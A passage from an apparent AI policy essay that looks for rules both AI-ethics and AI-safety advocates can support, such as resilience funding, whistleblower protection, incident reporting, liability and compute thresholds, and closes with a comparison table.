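People who disagree about extinction may find it easier to agree on preparing for disasters in general. In a 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that warnings of extinction from AI are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. But they agree with the safety community that governments invest far too little in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents.

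Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. Before COVID, a report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year for most countries. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made specific recommendations, but governments never carried out most of them. They think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, because people who work in it rarely model catastrophic failures.

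This suggests that a broad safety coalition could ask for faster vaccine production and better protection for hospital computers. Someone who fears a superintelligent system and someone who fears a criminal with a chatbot can both support these measures without accepting the other's forecast. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI-assisted biological attacks as a problem for alignment research, since they see AI as something that amplifies existing risks. They could join safety researchers in supporting vaccine funding and still oppose much of the research those researchers want to fund.

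Resilience also does not address the central problems of either field. A well-prepared country can still have biased hiring tools. And if a future system could get around defences as fast as people built them, preparation would give people some extra time but might not be enough.

It is unclear whether voters would reward any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. But Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. People may rarely think of AI first but still care about it when a pollster brings it up. The NBC question also included data centres, which many voters may oppose for local reasons.

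### Which rules survive if one side is wrong?

One way to judge a rule is to ask whether it would still be worth having if either agenda's premises were false. In one case, severe loss of control and other AI catastrophes never become a real danger. In the other, they are a real danger, but bias and opacity in current systems do little harm. A rule that is useful in both cases is a good candidate for an incompletely theorized agreement, because each group can support it without persuading the other.

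Whistleblower protection serves both agendas, because an employee can use the same legal protection to report a concealed bias test or break-in. But it depends on other laws. Transparency International U.S. (2025) opposed trading state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection, because employees would have fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement. Documentation and incident reporting also serve both agendas, provided that the law requires both kinds of information, since discrimination won't be reported on a form that has no place for it.

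Liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes, has a different weakness for each agenda. A rejected applicant usually can't prove that an algorithm discriminated. A catastrophe might be easier to trace, but the company couldn't pay for all the damage. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has too little reason to be careful.

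Compute thresholds are the most one-sided instrument. Engineers estimate the computing operations needed to train a language model as:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model can discriminate even if it is far too small to be covered by California's law or the FRONTIER Act, which both set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Pythia-70M, the model behind the biased classifier of professors and nurses, has 70 million parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The threshold is nearly 800,000 times as high.

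The table is accurate only if each rule covers the harms in question. An outside audit, for instance, helps both agendas only if the law requires different audits for hiring tools and frontier models.

| Instrument | What it does for AI ethics | What it does for AI safety | Worth having if catastrophic risk is negligible? | Worth having if present bias and opacity do little harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
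| Documentation | Reveals whom the data cover and which groups face more errors | Reveals test results and safeguards | Yes | Yes, for frontier models |
| Incident reporting | Finds patterns that no single victim can see | Finds rare failures that tests miss | Yes, if discrimination counts as an incident | Yes, especially if near misses count |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report concealed discrimination | Lets staff report concealed dangers | Yes | Yes |
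| Outside audit | Measures unequal treatment | Checks whether controls work | Yes, for tools that make decisions about people | Yes, for frontier developers |
| Liability | Compensates victims who can prove their case | Deters carelessness, but only up to what a company can pay | Yes | Yes, but not enough alone |
| Compute thresholds | Very little, since small models can discriminate | Directs duties at the most capable models | Hardly | Yes, though compute is a rough proxy for danger |
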